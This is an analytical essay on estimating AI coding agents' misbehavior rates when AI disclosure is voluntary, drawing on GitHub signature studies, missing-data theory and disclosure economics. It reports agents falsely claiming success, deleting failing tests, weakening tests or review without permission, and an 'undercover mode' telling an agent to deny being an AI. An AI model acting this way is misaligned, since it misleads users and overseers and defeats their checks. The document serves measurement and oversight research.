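# Estimating AI agent misbehavior rates when disclosure of AI involvement is voluntary

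## The rate to be estimated and the records it is estimated from

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools, such as writing and submitting code or operating a browser. Agents sometimes misbehave by falsely reporting success or making unauthorized changes. To estimate how often this happens in ordinary use, researchers rely largely on public records, especially those of GitHub, a website where software projects keep their code. Programmers there save each change as a commit and submit one or more commits to a project as a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject. If an agent wrote a commit, the attached message may contain a line such as "Co-Authored-By: Claude". Because this line is optional, statistics on agents cover only the agent-written commits that include one.

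*Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment. The commits carried no sign of an agent, and the contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. The available evidence does not settle who was right. A dataset that classifies commits by such signs would label these as human, so if an agent did write them, it would wrongly attribute any faults in the code to humans.

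If agents misbehave equally often whether or not their involvement is disclosed, leaving out the undisclosed work mainly makes the estimate less precise. If they misbehave more often in undisclosed work, the published rate is too low, and collecting more disclosed commits will not correct it.

### Misbehavior, units and disclosure

Misbehavior here means an agent action that counts as a failure, and each statistic needs a definition of which actions count. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, searched the logs of 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected. Their data therefore omit false reports that the developer never noticed and small coding errors that the developer fixed by hand without comment. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a study on the forum LessWrong, covers 8,600 sessions,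 some of them from a public collection that Tang and colleagues also used. In that study, a language model compared the agent's claims with the evidence in the log, so a baseless "all tests pass" counts even if nobody complained.

Of the 16,118 episodes that Tang and colleagues found, 22.58% involved inaccurate self-reporting, or about 18 episodes per 100 sessions. In the LessWrong study, 1.8% of the public sessions contained severe overselling of success. Much of the gap is probably because that study counted only flagrant or consequential cases as "severe". A reader who took both numbers as "the rate of false success reports" would be off by a factor of ten for reasons unrelated to disclosure.

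The unit is whatever the denominator counts: a single action, a session, a code change, or a whole deployment of an agent. Earlier studies of coding agents have used repositories (a project's whole store of code), pull requests, commits and files. Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, ran automatic code checkers before and after each of 302,579 commits that carried a sign of an AI tool. They counted 484,366 newly introduced issues, most of them matters of maintainability such as unused variables. The same issues yield very different headlines:

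| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Issues per commit | 1.6 |
| Commits with at least one issue | 9.1% |
| Repositories with at least one issue | 62.6% |

Commits average 1.6 issues each, although only 9.1% have any, because the affected commits contain 17.5 issues each on average. A repository in this dataset holds 48 of the commits on average, and one commit with an issue is enough to put it in the bottom row. The ranking of the tools also depends on the measure. Gemini had the highest share of commits with an issue (14.8%) and GitHub Copilot the lowest (7.5%), but Claude had the most issues per commit (1.95) and Devin the fewest (0.89), with Gemini in the middle.

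Sessions raise the same difficulty because they differ in length. Tang and colleagues report 0.132 episodes per turn when developers used an agent inside a code editor and 0.051 when they used one from the command line, a ratio of 2.6. But command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five developer messages compared with three in editor sessions. The paper's breakdown of episodes implies roughly 0.85 per editor session and 0.68 per command-line session, a ratio of about 1.25.

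AI involvement comes in degrees. One project in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), a study of contribution guidelines, requires contributors to classify every pull request as fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated, or mostly human-written. The last level includes work done without AI. Autocompletion is a form of AI involvement, but it isn't agent activity because it doesn't carry out multi-step tasks. The contributor to the media player admitted AI involvement in the broad sense that includes autocompletion, but denied agent activity.

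Agent activity is disclosed if it carries a public sign that an AI was involved, and undisclosed if it does not. In *Self-Admitted GenAI Usage in Open-Source Software*, Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2025) similarly searched commit messages, code comments and documentation for explicit references to generative AI. They searched more than 200,000 repositories and found 1,292 such references in 156 of them. A sign in the record itself, such as a bot account or a "Co-Authored-By" line, is a signature. Because whoever makes the commit also writes the signature, *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of security fixes, refers only to "candidate" AI-associated work. Researchers can also miss signatures. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reports that searching by a single method can undercount Claude Code commits by a factor of up to 30.

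Whether work counts as disclosed also depends on the unit of study. A pull request may have a signature when the commits inside it have none, so the same work counts as disclosed in a study of pull requests but undisclosed in a study of commits.

### Counts, rates and comparisons

A count of incidents is the easiest figure to produce. Researchers at Georgia Tech count security flaws that AI coding tools introduced and publish them in a public tracker, Vibe Security Radar. They start from published security advisories, find the commit that repaired each flaw, trace the faulty lines back to the commit that introduced them, and check that commit for an AI tool's signature. Georgia Tech's *Bad Vibes* reports 74 confirmed cases, 18 from seven months of 2025 and 56 from the first three months of 2026.

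Such a count shows that AI agents do introduce vulnerabilities, and if the attributions are right, it is a minimum. But it is a poor guide to whether agents are getting worse. The monthly figure rose from 6 in January 2026 to 35 in March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, and heavier use of agents, more error-prone agents or more frequent signatures could each produce that rise. Dividing the 74 cases by the 43,000 advisories that the team scanned gives the share of published flaws that trace back to signed AI code, which does not measure how often agents introduce flaws.

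The denominator of a misbehavior rate is all the agent activity in which the misbehavior could have occurred. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* uses sessions as its denominator and puts severe "monitor evasion", the weakening of tests or review without the user's permission, at 1.9% of the public sessions. The paper adds that even a rate this low means a great many incidents once agents write a large share of all code. The number of incidents matters more than the rate for policy questions about total harm, but someone deciding whether to use an agent needs the rate.

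Two rates can be compared only if they have the same definition and unit and come from records that are incomplete in the same way. The last condition is the hardest to meet. Claude Code appears most often in the Georgia Tech tracker, but the tracker's founder, Hanqing Zhao, told Infosecurity Magazine that this is mostly because the tool "always leaves a signature", whereas Copilot's inline suggestions leave no trace. The LessWrong post warns against comparing models in its own results, since each model ran on a different and non-random part of the data.

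Undisclosed AI use also complicates comparisons with humans. Liu and colleagues decided against a human baseline because developers may use AI without leaving a trace, so the supposedly human commits would include an unknown amount of AI work. Horikawa and colleagues use a group labeled "Human", from which they removed known bots, but they state that the label means only the absence of a recognized AI signature.

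### Unseen activity and unlabeled faults

Undisclosed activity can be absent from the records in two ways. In the first, nobody outside sees the activity at all. The session logs that Tang and colleagues analyzed come from developers who used one of two logging tools and chose to make their logs public. Everyone else's sessions, including most of those inside companies, are missing from that data. An analyst doesn't know how many of these missing sessions there were or how many contained misbehavior.

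In the second, the fault is public and only the AI involvement is hidden. OpenClaw, an open-source project, has more than 300 security advisories. Zhao says it relies heavily on vibe coding, the practice of having an AI write software that people barely read, but its developers have removed most traces of the AI tools. The tracker's team could confirm about 20 of the flaws as AI-linked. Zhao estimates from cases like this one that the true number of AI-linked flaws across open-source software is five to ten times what the team detects.

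The second kind of record contains more information because it sets an upper limit. The number of known flaws in OpenClaw that agents caused cannot exceed the total number of known flaws, while private sessions provide no such limit. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a survey of what incomplete data can establish, makes a similar distinction by treating selectively observed data separately from measurement error and the combination of datasets.

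### Notation and a running example

Four quantities recur in everything that follows. The disclosure rate, π, is the share of all agent activity that is disclosed. The disclosed rate, q1, is the misbehavior rate among disclosed activity, and the undisclosed rate, q0, is the misbehavior rate among the remainder. The true rate, q, is the misbehavior rate among all agent activity, and it is the average of the other two rates, weighted by how much activity falls in each group:

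q = π q1 + (1 − π) q0

This formula includes only agents' work, which makes π harder to find than it may seem. *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) reports that 0.43% of 2026 pull requests carried a disclosure in the median quantum-computing project, compared with 4.56% in the median project from a group of other scientific software. Those are percentages of all pull requests, including human ones, so calculating π from them would require knowing how many of the pull requests agents wrote.

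The numbers in the following example are invented. Agents carry out 100,000 actions of some kind. Their users disclose 60,000 of them.

| | Actions | Misbehaviors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed | 60,000 | 600 | 1% |
| Undisclosed | 40,000 | 2,000 | 5% |
| All agent actions | 100,000 | 2,600 | 2.6% |

The overall rate is q = 0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.6%. An analyst who sees only the first row would report 1%. Having sixty million disclosed actions instead of 60,000 would make that estimate more precise, but it would still be 1%.

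Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, distinguishes statistical imprecision, which comes from having only a sample, from identification problems, which persist however large the sample grows. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the available kind, together with stated assumptions, would determine its value. Disclosed actions identify q1. Whether they also identify q depends on what one is willing to assume about the second row.

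### Missing completely at random, at random, and not at random

Statisticians classify such assumptions by why the data are missing. Until the 1970s, according to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers commonly assumed that gaps arose totally at random. In 1976 Donald Rubin described a weaker condition, which he called "missing at random", under which an analyst may still ignore the process that produced the gaps. Textbooks usually present this term together with "missing completely at random", but Rubin's paper does not use the second term, as *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out.

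For each agent action, let Y be 1 if the action was misbehavior and 0 if not, let D be 1 if AI involvement was disclosed and 0 if not, and let X be the characteristics recorded for every action, such as project and task type. The analyst sees Y only where D is 1.

Data are missing completely at random if P(D = 1 | Y, X) = P(D = 1), meaning that neither the outcome nor anything on record affects the chance of disclosure. Suppose a vendor tests a new default by turning the signature on for a random 60% of actions, and users don't change the setting. Then q1 and q0 are equal, and the published rate differs from the true rate only by sampling error.

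Data are missing at random (MAR) if P(D = 1 | Y, X) = P(D = 1 | X): among cases alike in recorded characteristics, whether data are missing does not depend on the missing values. Project policy could work like this. All eight of the other scientific projects in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* ask contributors to disclose AI use, but only three of the eleven quantum projects do. Imagine that agents do easy work in projects that ask and hard work in projects that don't, and that within each type of project disclosure has nothing to do with how the action turned out:

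| Type of project | Disclosed actions | Undisclosed actions | Misbehavior rate, disclosed or not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for disclosure | 54,000 | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Does not ask | 6,000 | 36,000 | 5.5% |

In the running example, the disclosed column contains 270 + 330 = 600 misbehaviors and the undisclosed column 20 + 1,980 = 2,000. The published rate is still 1%, but the analyst can now correct it. The disclosed actions give the rate within each type of project, and weighting those rates by each type's share of all actions (58,000 and 42,000) gives 0.58 × 0.5% + 0.42 × 5.5% = 2.6%. This correction requires the total number of actions for each type, including undisclosed ones. If none of the undisclosed activity can be seen, those totals have to come from another source.

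Data are missing not at random (MNAR) if the chance of disclosure depends on the outcome even among cases alike in X. This happens, for example, when a developer discovers that the agent has deleted a failing test and removes its signature before submitting the change. The running example is also consistent with MNAR. Developers would disclose 600 of the 2,600 misbehaviors, or 23%, and 59,400 of the 97,400 other actions, or 61%. If these proportions were the same in every project, and agents misbehaved equally often in each, every project would have a disclosed rate of 1% and reweighting by project would leave the estimate at 1%. The data cannot show which mechanism is at work, as *Multiple imputation and test-wise deletion for causal discovery with incomplete cohort data* (2021) notes of MAR in general.

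Data are MAR only relative to a particular set of variables, and *A mechanistic characterization of missingness at random* (Mathur, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds this into its notation. Deleting the column for project type from the policy example makes the same data MNAR. But an analyst should not necessarily adjust for everything on record, because the paper also shows that adjusting for even a fully recorded variable can create a violation that was not there before. The length of the review discussion might be such a variable. If reviewers write more about disclosed changes and also more about faulty ones, then among changes with long discussions the disclosed ones will tend to be less faulty, even if disclosure was random. Today's usual definition of MAR is also stricter than Rubin's. Rubin's condition concerned only the pattern of missing values that actually occurred, whereas the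 stricter one must hold for every pattern that could have occurred. The stricter condition justifies expecting estimates to settle on the true value as data accumulate.

The discussion so far assumes that Y is the missing entry. For OpenClaw's flaws, the missing entry is authorship, and the missing at random (MAR) assumption almost inevitably fails. Developers sometimes disclose that an agent did the work but rarely label their own work as human, so whether authorship is recorded depends on whether an agent or a human did the work. A project that requires every contributor to declare a level of AI involvement, including none, is an exception.

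## How much agent activity carries no AI label

Estimating the disclosure rate π requires knowing how much agent activity carries a public sign of AI and how much agent activity there is in total. Researchers can count the activity that carries a sign, although the result depends heavily on where they look, but they can only infer the total.

### Signatures and who can remove them

On GitHub, an agent's signature can appear in the account that submits the work, the commit message, the author's name, the branch name (a branch is a separate line of work within a project), or files stored with the code. Agents that operate a browser can identify themselves in the user-agent string, a line of text that the browser sends to each website it visits.

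| Signature | Example | Who can remove or omit it |
|---|---|---|
| Bot account | Devin opens pull requests from its own account | The vendor, though a user can resubmit the work personally |
| Line in the commit message (a "trailer") | "Co-Authored-By: Claude" | The user |
| Suffix on the author's name | "(aider)" | The user |
| Branch name or pull-request label | A branch name starting with "codex/" | The user |
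| Configuration or instruction file | CLAUDE.md | The user, by keeping the file out of the repository |
| User-agent string | A string that names the agent | Mainly the product's developer |

Claude Code adds a co-author line by default, but users can turn it off with one setting. Codex does not sign its commits, but it gives its branches a recognizable prefix, which users can change. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who wrote long instructions telling Claude Code not to sign or set up an automatic job to delete Codex's labels. Other developers check the agent's work and then commit it by hand, which also leaves no signature, even if they didn't mean to hide anything.

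Disclosure depends partly on the choice of tool. According to *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules open pull requests from bot accounts, while Claude Code, Codex and usually Cursor open them from the developer's own account.

The share of agent activity that carries a label also depends on each project's rules, so two projects that use agents equally can leave very different records. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) examined the instruction files for agents in 22,854 popular GitHub repositories. Among repositories with rules on commit messages, 7.5% forbid crediting an AI, and about half as many (59 repositories) require it. Rules on pull requests more often require disclosure of AI use (5.8%) than forbid it (1.9%). These percentages are approximate because language models did the classification and a human checked only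 60 statements.

A rise or fall in one signature may also reflect only a product update. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026), a companion paper to *Agentic Much?*, notes that Claude Code's workflow did not include pull requests until 29 September 2025. On 18 September 2026, Claude Code began to read AGENTS.md, an instruction file that many tools share. Zarzycki found that by October, 2,566 of the 6,006 repositories with instruction files had only AGENTS.md, which does not reveal which agent the project uses.

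### The 30-fold gap for Claude Code

*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, by Arsham Khosravani and Audris Mockus, reports the widest search for signatures so far. They used an archive of more than 180 million repositories and sorted agents by four types of trace: bot accounts, text in commit messages, suffixes on author names, and configuration files with almost no matching commits. Copilot belonged to the last type in December 2024. Its instruction file appeared in 92,276 projects, but Copilot left traces in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

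In the October 2025 snapshot of the archive, a search for commits by Claude Code's own account returned 28,154. Searching the text of commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, so the account search alone undercounted 30-fold. In the April 2026 snapshot, the undercount was 25-fold.

The smaller number is 3.3% of the larger because it comes from a narrower search for voluntary signatures. This percentage is not a disclosure rate, since all 850,157 commits matched a signature and therefore count as disclosed. Calculating π also requires the number of Claude Code commits without any signature. π would be 0.5 if there were another 850,157 of those, and 0.1 if there were nine times that many. The census cannot distinguish these cases because its recall, the share of all Claude Code commits that it finds, is unknown.

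The number of AI-labeled commits a search finds can depend heavily on its wording. Replit, a tool that commits its own work automatically, is an example. The phrase "Generated by Replit" matched four commits in the October 2025 snapshot. When Khosravani and Mockus added the other line that Replit normally writes, they found 312,705. All of that work had been disclosed, but the first search missed it.

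Broad searches also pick up false matches. In hand-checked samples covering several agents, 75% of the message matches from October 2025 were correct, as were 90.5% of those from April 2026. The paper calls its combined total a lower bound on Claude Code's activity. That is true only if the total misses more commits than it wrongly includes, which is likely but not certain.

### Commits and pull requests reveal different agents

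Most studies of coding agents count either commits or pull requests. The best-known collection of pull requests, AIDev, contains 932,791 of them from five agents, dated December 2024 to July 2025. Khosravani and Mockus set it beside their own commit counts:

| Agent | Pull requests in AIDev | Commits in the census |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
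| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

Codex has by far the most pull requests but almost no commits attributed to it. One reason is that maintainers often "squash" a pull request, merging its commits into a single new one, which removes the agent's name. An analyst who looked only at commits would conclude that Codex users disclose almost nothing, although AIDev identified more than 800,000 Codex pull requests from public signs. Claude Code has many attributed commits but relatively few pull requests. Over the period that AIDev covers, a count of pull requests misses 79% of the repositories where the census found Claude Code commits.

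Commits and pull requests also contain different kinds of work. Devin appears often in both, so we can compare them for a single tool. Among Devin's contributions with a stated type, new features make up 45% of pull requests but 21% of commits, and bug fixes make up 27% of pull requests but 46% of commits. The two samples come from different repositories, which may explain part of the difference. But if agents fail more often at some tasks than at others, the same tool will have different misbehavior rates in studies of commits and studies of pull requests, even if everyone discloses AI involvement.

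### Agent work filed under "human"

AIDev also includes 6,618 pull requests labeled as human based on the account that submitted them. *AgenTag* (2026), a study of how to recognize agents by their style, searched these for explicit signs of AI use, such as a co-author line naming an AI tool, and found them in 334, or 5.0%. The search excluded generic co-author and sign-off lines, which human developers often use. Including them would have roughly tripled the figure. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) removed 1,044 pull requests (15.8%) from the same group after a manual check, but these included ordinary bots unrelated to AI.

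The 5.0% is sometimes useful as a minimum for the share of agent work in a "human" comparison group. It does not measure undisclosed work, since each of the 334 pull requests carried a publicly visible sign of agent involvement. Any undisclosed ones are among the other 6,284. Identifying agents by both the account and the text of the pull request avoids part of this problem. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) used both and identified 2,830,284 pull requests by agents.

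Human work is also sometimes attributed to agents. For *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026), a researcher read 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents. The agent had made substantive changes in 88.9% of them, and a human had written the substantive code in 6.2%. So the disclosed rate, q1, can include some human mistakes.

### Projects that use agents without signing

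Configuration files can provide some evidence of unsigned agent activity. If a project contains instructions for an agent but no commits signed by it, someone may be using the agent without disclosing it.

Robbes and colleagues looked for both kinds of trace in 128,018 active GitHub projects in February 2026. They found agent files in 12,861. Another 2,606 had no visible agent files but named them in .gitignore, which lists files to keep out of the repository. Of these 15,467 projects, 61% also had commits with signs of an agent. The share was similar for Claude alone in the 180-million-repository census, where 63.6% of the 21,078 projects with a Claude configuration file had at least one commit with a Claude signature.

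The remaining 36% to 39% of projects had no signed commits. If agents were active in all of these projects, their disclosure rate for commits would be zero, and the average across all projects could be no higher than about 0.64. But some of them probably tried an agent once and gave it up, so they have no agent activity to disclose. Low activity explains part of the gap. When Robbes and colleagues kept only projects with at least ten commits since adoption, the share without any signed commits fell to 27%.

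The same study uses this overlap to estimate how many projects use agents without leaving either kind of trace:

1. Adding the 15,467 projects with file traces to the 12,951 with only commit traces gives 28,418 visible adopters, or 22.2% of all projects.
2. Commit signatures reveal only 61% of the projects that have agent files. Suppose they also reveal 61% of the adopters that have no such files.
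3. The 12,951 would then represent 12,951 / 0.61, or about 21,220 projects, for a total of 36,687 adopters, or 28.7%.

On these numbers, 77% of the projects that use agents show some trace of them. Robbes and colleagues call their high estimate a very rough approximation. The second step is the weak one because developers who keep agent files private may well also turn off signatures, in which case there are more hidden adopters than the calculation allows for. The 77% is also a share of projects rather than commits, and a project counts as visible even if only one in a thousand of its commits is signed.

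People who acknowledge using AI can still leave no agent signatures in their commits. *Visible Adoption, Untracked Contribution* (2026) examined 181,555 commits by three cohorts of students on a prototyping course and found no co-author lines from agents. Students who acknowledged AI did so in prose, such as in the project's README file. Some may only have copied code from a chatbot, which would not be agent activity, but a search for commit signatures would also miss any who used agents.

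### Disclosure as a share of all contributions

Another approach is to measure disclosed AI work as a share of everything contributed, by humans and agents together. Call this share d, and let a be the share of all contributions that agents made. Then

π = d / a

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* reports medians for pull requests of 0.43% in quantum projects and 4.56% in mainstream scientific software, which are values of d. The medians for commits are closer, at 0.57% and 1.54%, but the commit search covered only attribution lines, not disclosures in prose.

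These figures are compatible with very different disclosure rates, depending on a. If agents made 10% of the pull requests in the median mainstream project, π would be 46%. If they made half, it would be 9%. For the median quantum project, the same assumptions give 4.3% and 0.9%. Quantum developers may use agents less, so the tenfold difference between the groups doesn't mean that they are less open about AI. In the paper's survey of the quantum software community, 715 of 917 respondents said they used AI for quantum tasks, but those tasks included reading papers and learning concepts, so the result can't be used as an estimate of a.

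A single person can also determine a project's disclosure rate. In one project, half of the 2026 commits carried an AI disclosure, and one maintainer had made 1,107 of the project's 1,145 commits with disclosures. If that maintainer had turned the signature off, the project would have appeared to use almost no AI.

### Agents on the web

Outside software development, the evidence is about products' default behavior. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, using public information and correspondence with their developers. For 21 of them, it found no documentation that the agent tells users or third parties by default that it is AI. Business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the customer who deploys the agent.

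Technical signs of AI involvement are also inconsistent. Seven of the 30 products publish stable user-agent strings and the network addresses they use, so that a website can check a visitor's identity. Six use strings resembling those of the Chrome browser and connect from home or local addresses, which makes their traffic look human. A user-agent string alone is easy to fake. Only ChatGPT Agent signs its requests cryptographically, which lets a website verify them against a key that OpenAI publishes.

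These product counts come from documentation. Staufer and colleagues did not test how the agents behave, and companies gave substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. An agent with no documented default of identifying itself may still do so. The counts also don't measure traffic, and one popular product can send more than the other 29 combined.

The same company can send both declared and undeclared traffic. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a browser agent called Comet, publishes user-agent strings for its services. Yet Cloudflare, which handles and protects traffic for many websites, documented undeclared Perplexity crawlers that used generic identification to get around blocks. Amazon also threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent. Perplexity says an AI assistant fetching a page for a user works "just like a human assistant". Neither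 dispute provides a disclosure rate for agents, because crawlers that collect pages are not necessarily agents carrying out tasks, and counts of undeclared requests include only those that someone has recognized.

### The range of π for each kind of activity

Because a cannot exceed 1, the formula π = d / a means that π is at least d, which is its value if agents made every contribution. The middle column of the table below relies only on this minimum and on the detected signatures being genuine.

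| Activity | Range of π from the data alone | With an added assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code commits (Khosravani and Mockus) | Above 0, up to 1 | None available |
| Commits in projects with a Claude configuration file, averaged by project (same source) | Above 0, up to 1 | At most 0.64 if all the projects use Claude |
| Projects that use agents and show any trace of it (Robbes and colleagues) | 0.22 to 1 | 0.77 if adopters without agent files sign commits as often as those with them |
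| Pull requests, median mainstream scientific project (*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*) | 0.05 to 1 | 0.09 if agents made half of them |
| Pull requests, median quantum project (same source) | 0.004 to 1 | 0.009 if agents made half of them |
| Web browsing by agents (Staufer and colleagues) | 0 to 1 | None available |

The running example assumed a π of 0.6. That value fits every range in the middle column, and so would 0.3 or 0.9.

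## Why deployers disclose or conceal AI involvement

Even an exact value of π would not show how agents behave in undisclosed work. The running example assumed that they misbehave five times as often there as in disclosed work. The usual reason for expecting a higher rate is that deployers, the people and organizations that put agents to work, have the most to hide when their agents behave badly. The economic theory of disclosure explains why this reasoning is plausible and where it can fail.

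### Silence as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, and that nearly every seller will therefore disclose. Suppose five sellers offer products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Each can prove its product's quality at no cost, but cannot fake the proof. Buyers know this and pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If all five stay silent, buyers pay the average, 3. The sellers of the two best products can get 4 and 5 by disclosing, so they do. Buyers then expect an average of only 2 from anyone still silent, so the seller of quality 3 discloses, and then the seller of quality 2, which leaves only the seller of quality 1 with nothing to gain by disclosing.

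If AI labels worked this way, nearly all agent activity would carry one, and the small remainder would be the worst of it.

The result depends on its assumptions. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Verrecchia, 1983) adds a cost of disclosing. If proof costs 1.2 in the example, the seller of quality 3 would net 1.8 by disclosing but gets 2 by staying silent, so three of the five sellers stay silent. *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) considers managers who may have no information to disclose. If instead half the sellers at every quality level have no proof, buyers can't tell them from sellers who are hiding something. Buyers then pay about 2.6 for a silent seller's product, so sellers who know their quality is 1 or 2 profit from staying silent.

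Audiences may also be too trusting. In an experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, senders held private information and chose whether to reveal it to receivers. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the rest. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would react were accurate on average, and senders who expected receivers not to be suspicious of silence withheld more.

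### What an AI label reveals

A "Co-Authored-By: Claude" line shows that an agent took part, but not that the code works or that the agent reported its tests honestly. A deployer with an excellent agent therefore gains much less from the label than the seller of a good product gains from proof of quality. The absence of a label is also ambiguous, as in Dye's model, because people who work without AI have no AI involvement to disclose and usually can't prove that they used none. The media player contributor whose pull request the maintainer closed as probably AI-generated was in that position if their denial of using AI was true.

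Labeling agent work satisfies any rule that requires disclosure and, where a tool adds the label by default, saves the deployer the effort of turning it off. But reviewers may scrutinize labeled work more closely or reject it outright, so deployers who fear scrutiny are less likely to label. Some fear it because they know the agent's work is poor. Others have good work but face a hostile reviewer, or have an employer who wants the tool kept secret.

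With Y = 1 for misbehavior and D = 1 for disclosure, the gap between the two rates is

q0 − q1 = Cov(Y, 1 − D) / (π(1 − π))

Disclosure theory does not determine the sign of the covariance between misbehavior and concealment. The covariance is positive if the two tend to occur together, zero if they are unrelated, and negative if concealment tends to occur with good conduct. In the running example it is 0.0096, and dividing by 0.6 × 0.4 gives the gap of four percentage points between the misbehavior rates of concealed and disclosed agents.

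### What open-source projects require

Open-source projects' written rules affect the consequences of labeling a contribution as AI-assisted. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 AI policies, 245 from the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub and 36 from other well-known projects and organizations. Of these, 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, 46.6% give no guidance on disclosure, and 4.6% state that it isn't necessary. But the search found no AI policy in 88% of the 2,000 repositories, so by this count at most 7% of them require disclosure.

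Even contributors who obey these rules can leave records that a researcher misses. Of the policies that specify where to disclose, 65% require it in the pull-request description and 27% in the commit message. RustPython, a Python interpreter, requires an "Assisted-by" line and forbids the "Co-authored-by" line that coding agents commonly add. Other projects require disclosure only if the AI's share was "significant" or "substantial", and let contributors decide what that means.

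The rules are also new. In 2026, projects created 84 of the 92 policy files devoted entirely to AI, and they have already revised about half of the 92. The share of agent work that is labeled can therefore change within months because projects rewrote their rules, even if agents behave the same.

### Concealment by deployers with something to hide

In a project that bans AI-generated code, contributors who use agents have to conceal it or see their work rejected. Hora and colleagues found such bans in 14.9% of policies. Someone who ignores the ban may also skip the tests, which would make the undisclosed work worse. But many bans exist for reasons other than code quality, so a contributor could violate them with flawless code. For example, QEMU, a machine emulator, rejects AI output because its copyright status is unsettled, according to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026),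 a study of the rules of 67 prominent projects.

Penalties that depend on quality give a stronger reason to expect q0 to be higher than q1. Many policies include measures against "AI slop", or low-quality output produced in bulk. Hora and colleagues counted 188 such measures, of which 48% involved closing pull requests with little or no review and 21% involved banning users. Ghostty, a terminal program, blocks future contributions from people who submit bad and clearly AI-generated work, and names them on a public list that other projects may consult. Contributors therefore have good reason to make AI-generated code look human-written if they suspect it is poor, but risk little by labeling it if they have tested it carefully.

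People who use AI in bad faith have even less reason to admit it. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool, used to pay for reports of security flaws but stopped "to remove the incentives for submitting made up lies". Yang and colleagues treat this as a case of AI making worthless reports easier to produce. The case shows that a motive for bad-faith use exists, but it provides no figure for how many of the false reports came from agents.

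How maintainers treat labeled work is less clear than the policies suggest. GitHub's Spec Kit project wants disclosure so that reviewers know "how much scrutiny to apply", while Deno, a system for running JavaScript programs, promises "no penalty for using AI tools". Yang and colleagues write that little is known about how often contributors comply with disclosure rules, and they leave to future research whether the rules bias maintainers against labeled contributions. One incident they describe suggests a penalty. After a member of the technical committee of Node.js, another system for running JavaScript, submitted 19,000 lines generated with Claude Code, more than 80 developers petitioned for a ban on AI-assisted contributions. A single case can't establish a general bias, but deployers decide whether to disclose based on the reaction they expect, and a public quarrel like this may deter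 them from disclosing.

### Concealment for reasons unrelated to conduct

Much agent work probably lacks a label because of a tool's default settings or because a maintainer squashed the commits. Some projects also see no point in labels. The ClickHouse database project's policy calls AI "a normal developer's tool, similar to an IDE, an OS, or a keyboard" and doesn't require contributors to mention it. The Linux kernel project recently dropped its requirement to name the model in commit messages, to avoid giving software companies free advertising.

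Confidentiality is another reason to conceal AI involvement, and it became the subject of a public dispute in 2026. On March 31, Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code, including an "undercover mode" for work in public repositories. According to Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, the mode instructs the agent to leave out co-author lines and any mention of Claude or Anthropic. The blog post *Claude Code's Undercover Mode* adds that the feature exists only in the builds that Anthropic's own staff use.

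Critics objected that an AI was posing as a human. Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear* quotes an analysis by the developer Alex Kim, who thought hiding internal codenames was acceptable but objected to making the AI "actively pretend to be human". The magazine asked Anthropic for comment and got no reply. In joeyh.name's *banning all Anthropic employees*, a free-software maintainer argued that any project that requires contributors to certify the origin of their code should exclude Anthropic's staff and contractors.

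Others thought the feature mainly kept codenames and model identifiers out of public records. *Inside Claude Code* suggests it may have let Anthropic test advanced models. Confidentiality explains why the feature exists, but the instructions quoted on joeyh.name also prohibit "any mention that you are an AI", which is more than is needed to protect codenames.

The mode removed labels whether or not a change turned out well, so it is less likely to bias the estimates than a developer's decision to strip the label from a faulty commit. It could still bias them, because Anthropic's staff are probably more skilled with the tool than the average user and may have been using unreleased models with different failure rates. According to Kilo, which makes its own coding agent, the leaked files included measurements in which one model version did worse than another on a test of false claims. Tool defaults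 can also bias the estimates. If tools that label their work by default fail less often than tools that don't, q0 will exceed q1 even if no user tried to hide anything.

### Concealment by careful users

Experts may remove AI labels more often than careless users do. Someone who accepts whatever the agent produces will probably also accept its default commit message, which includes the label. The label is missing when an expert reads every line, rewrites some of it and commits the result by hand, perhaps feeling that the work is now their own.

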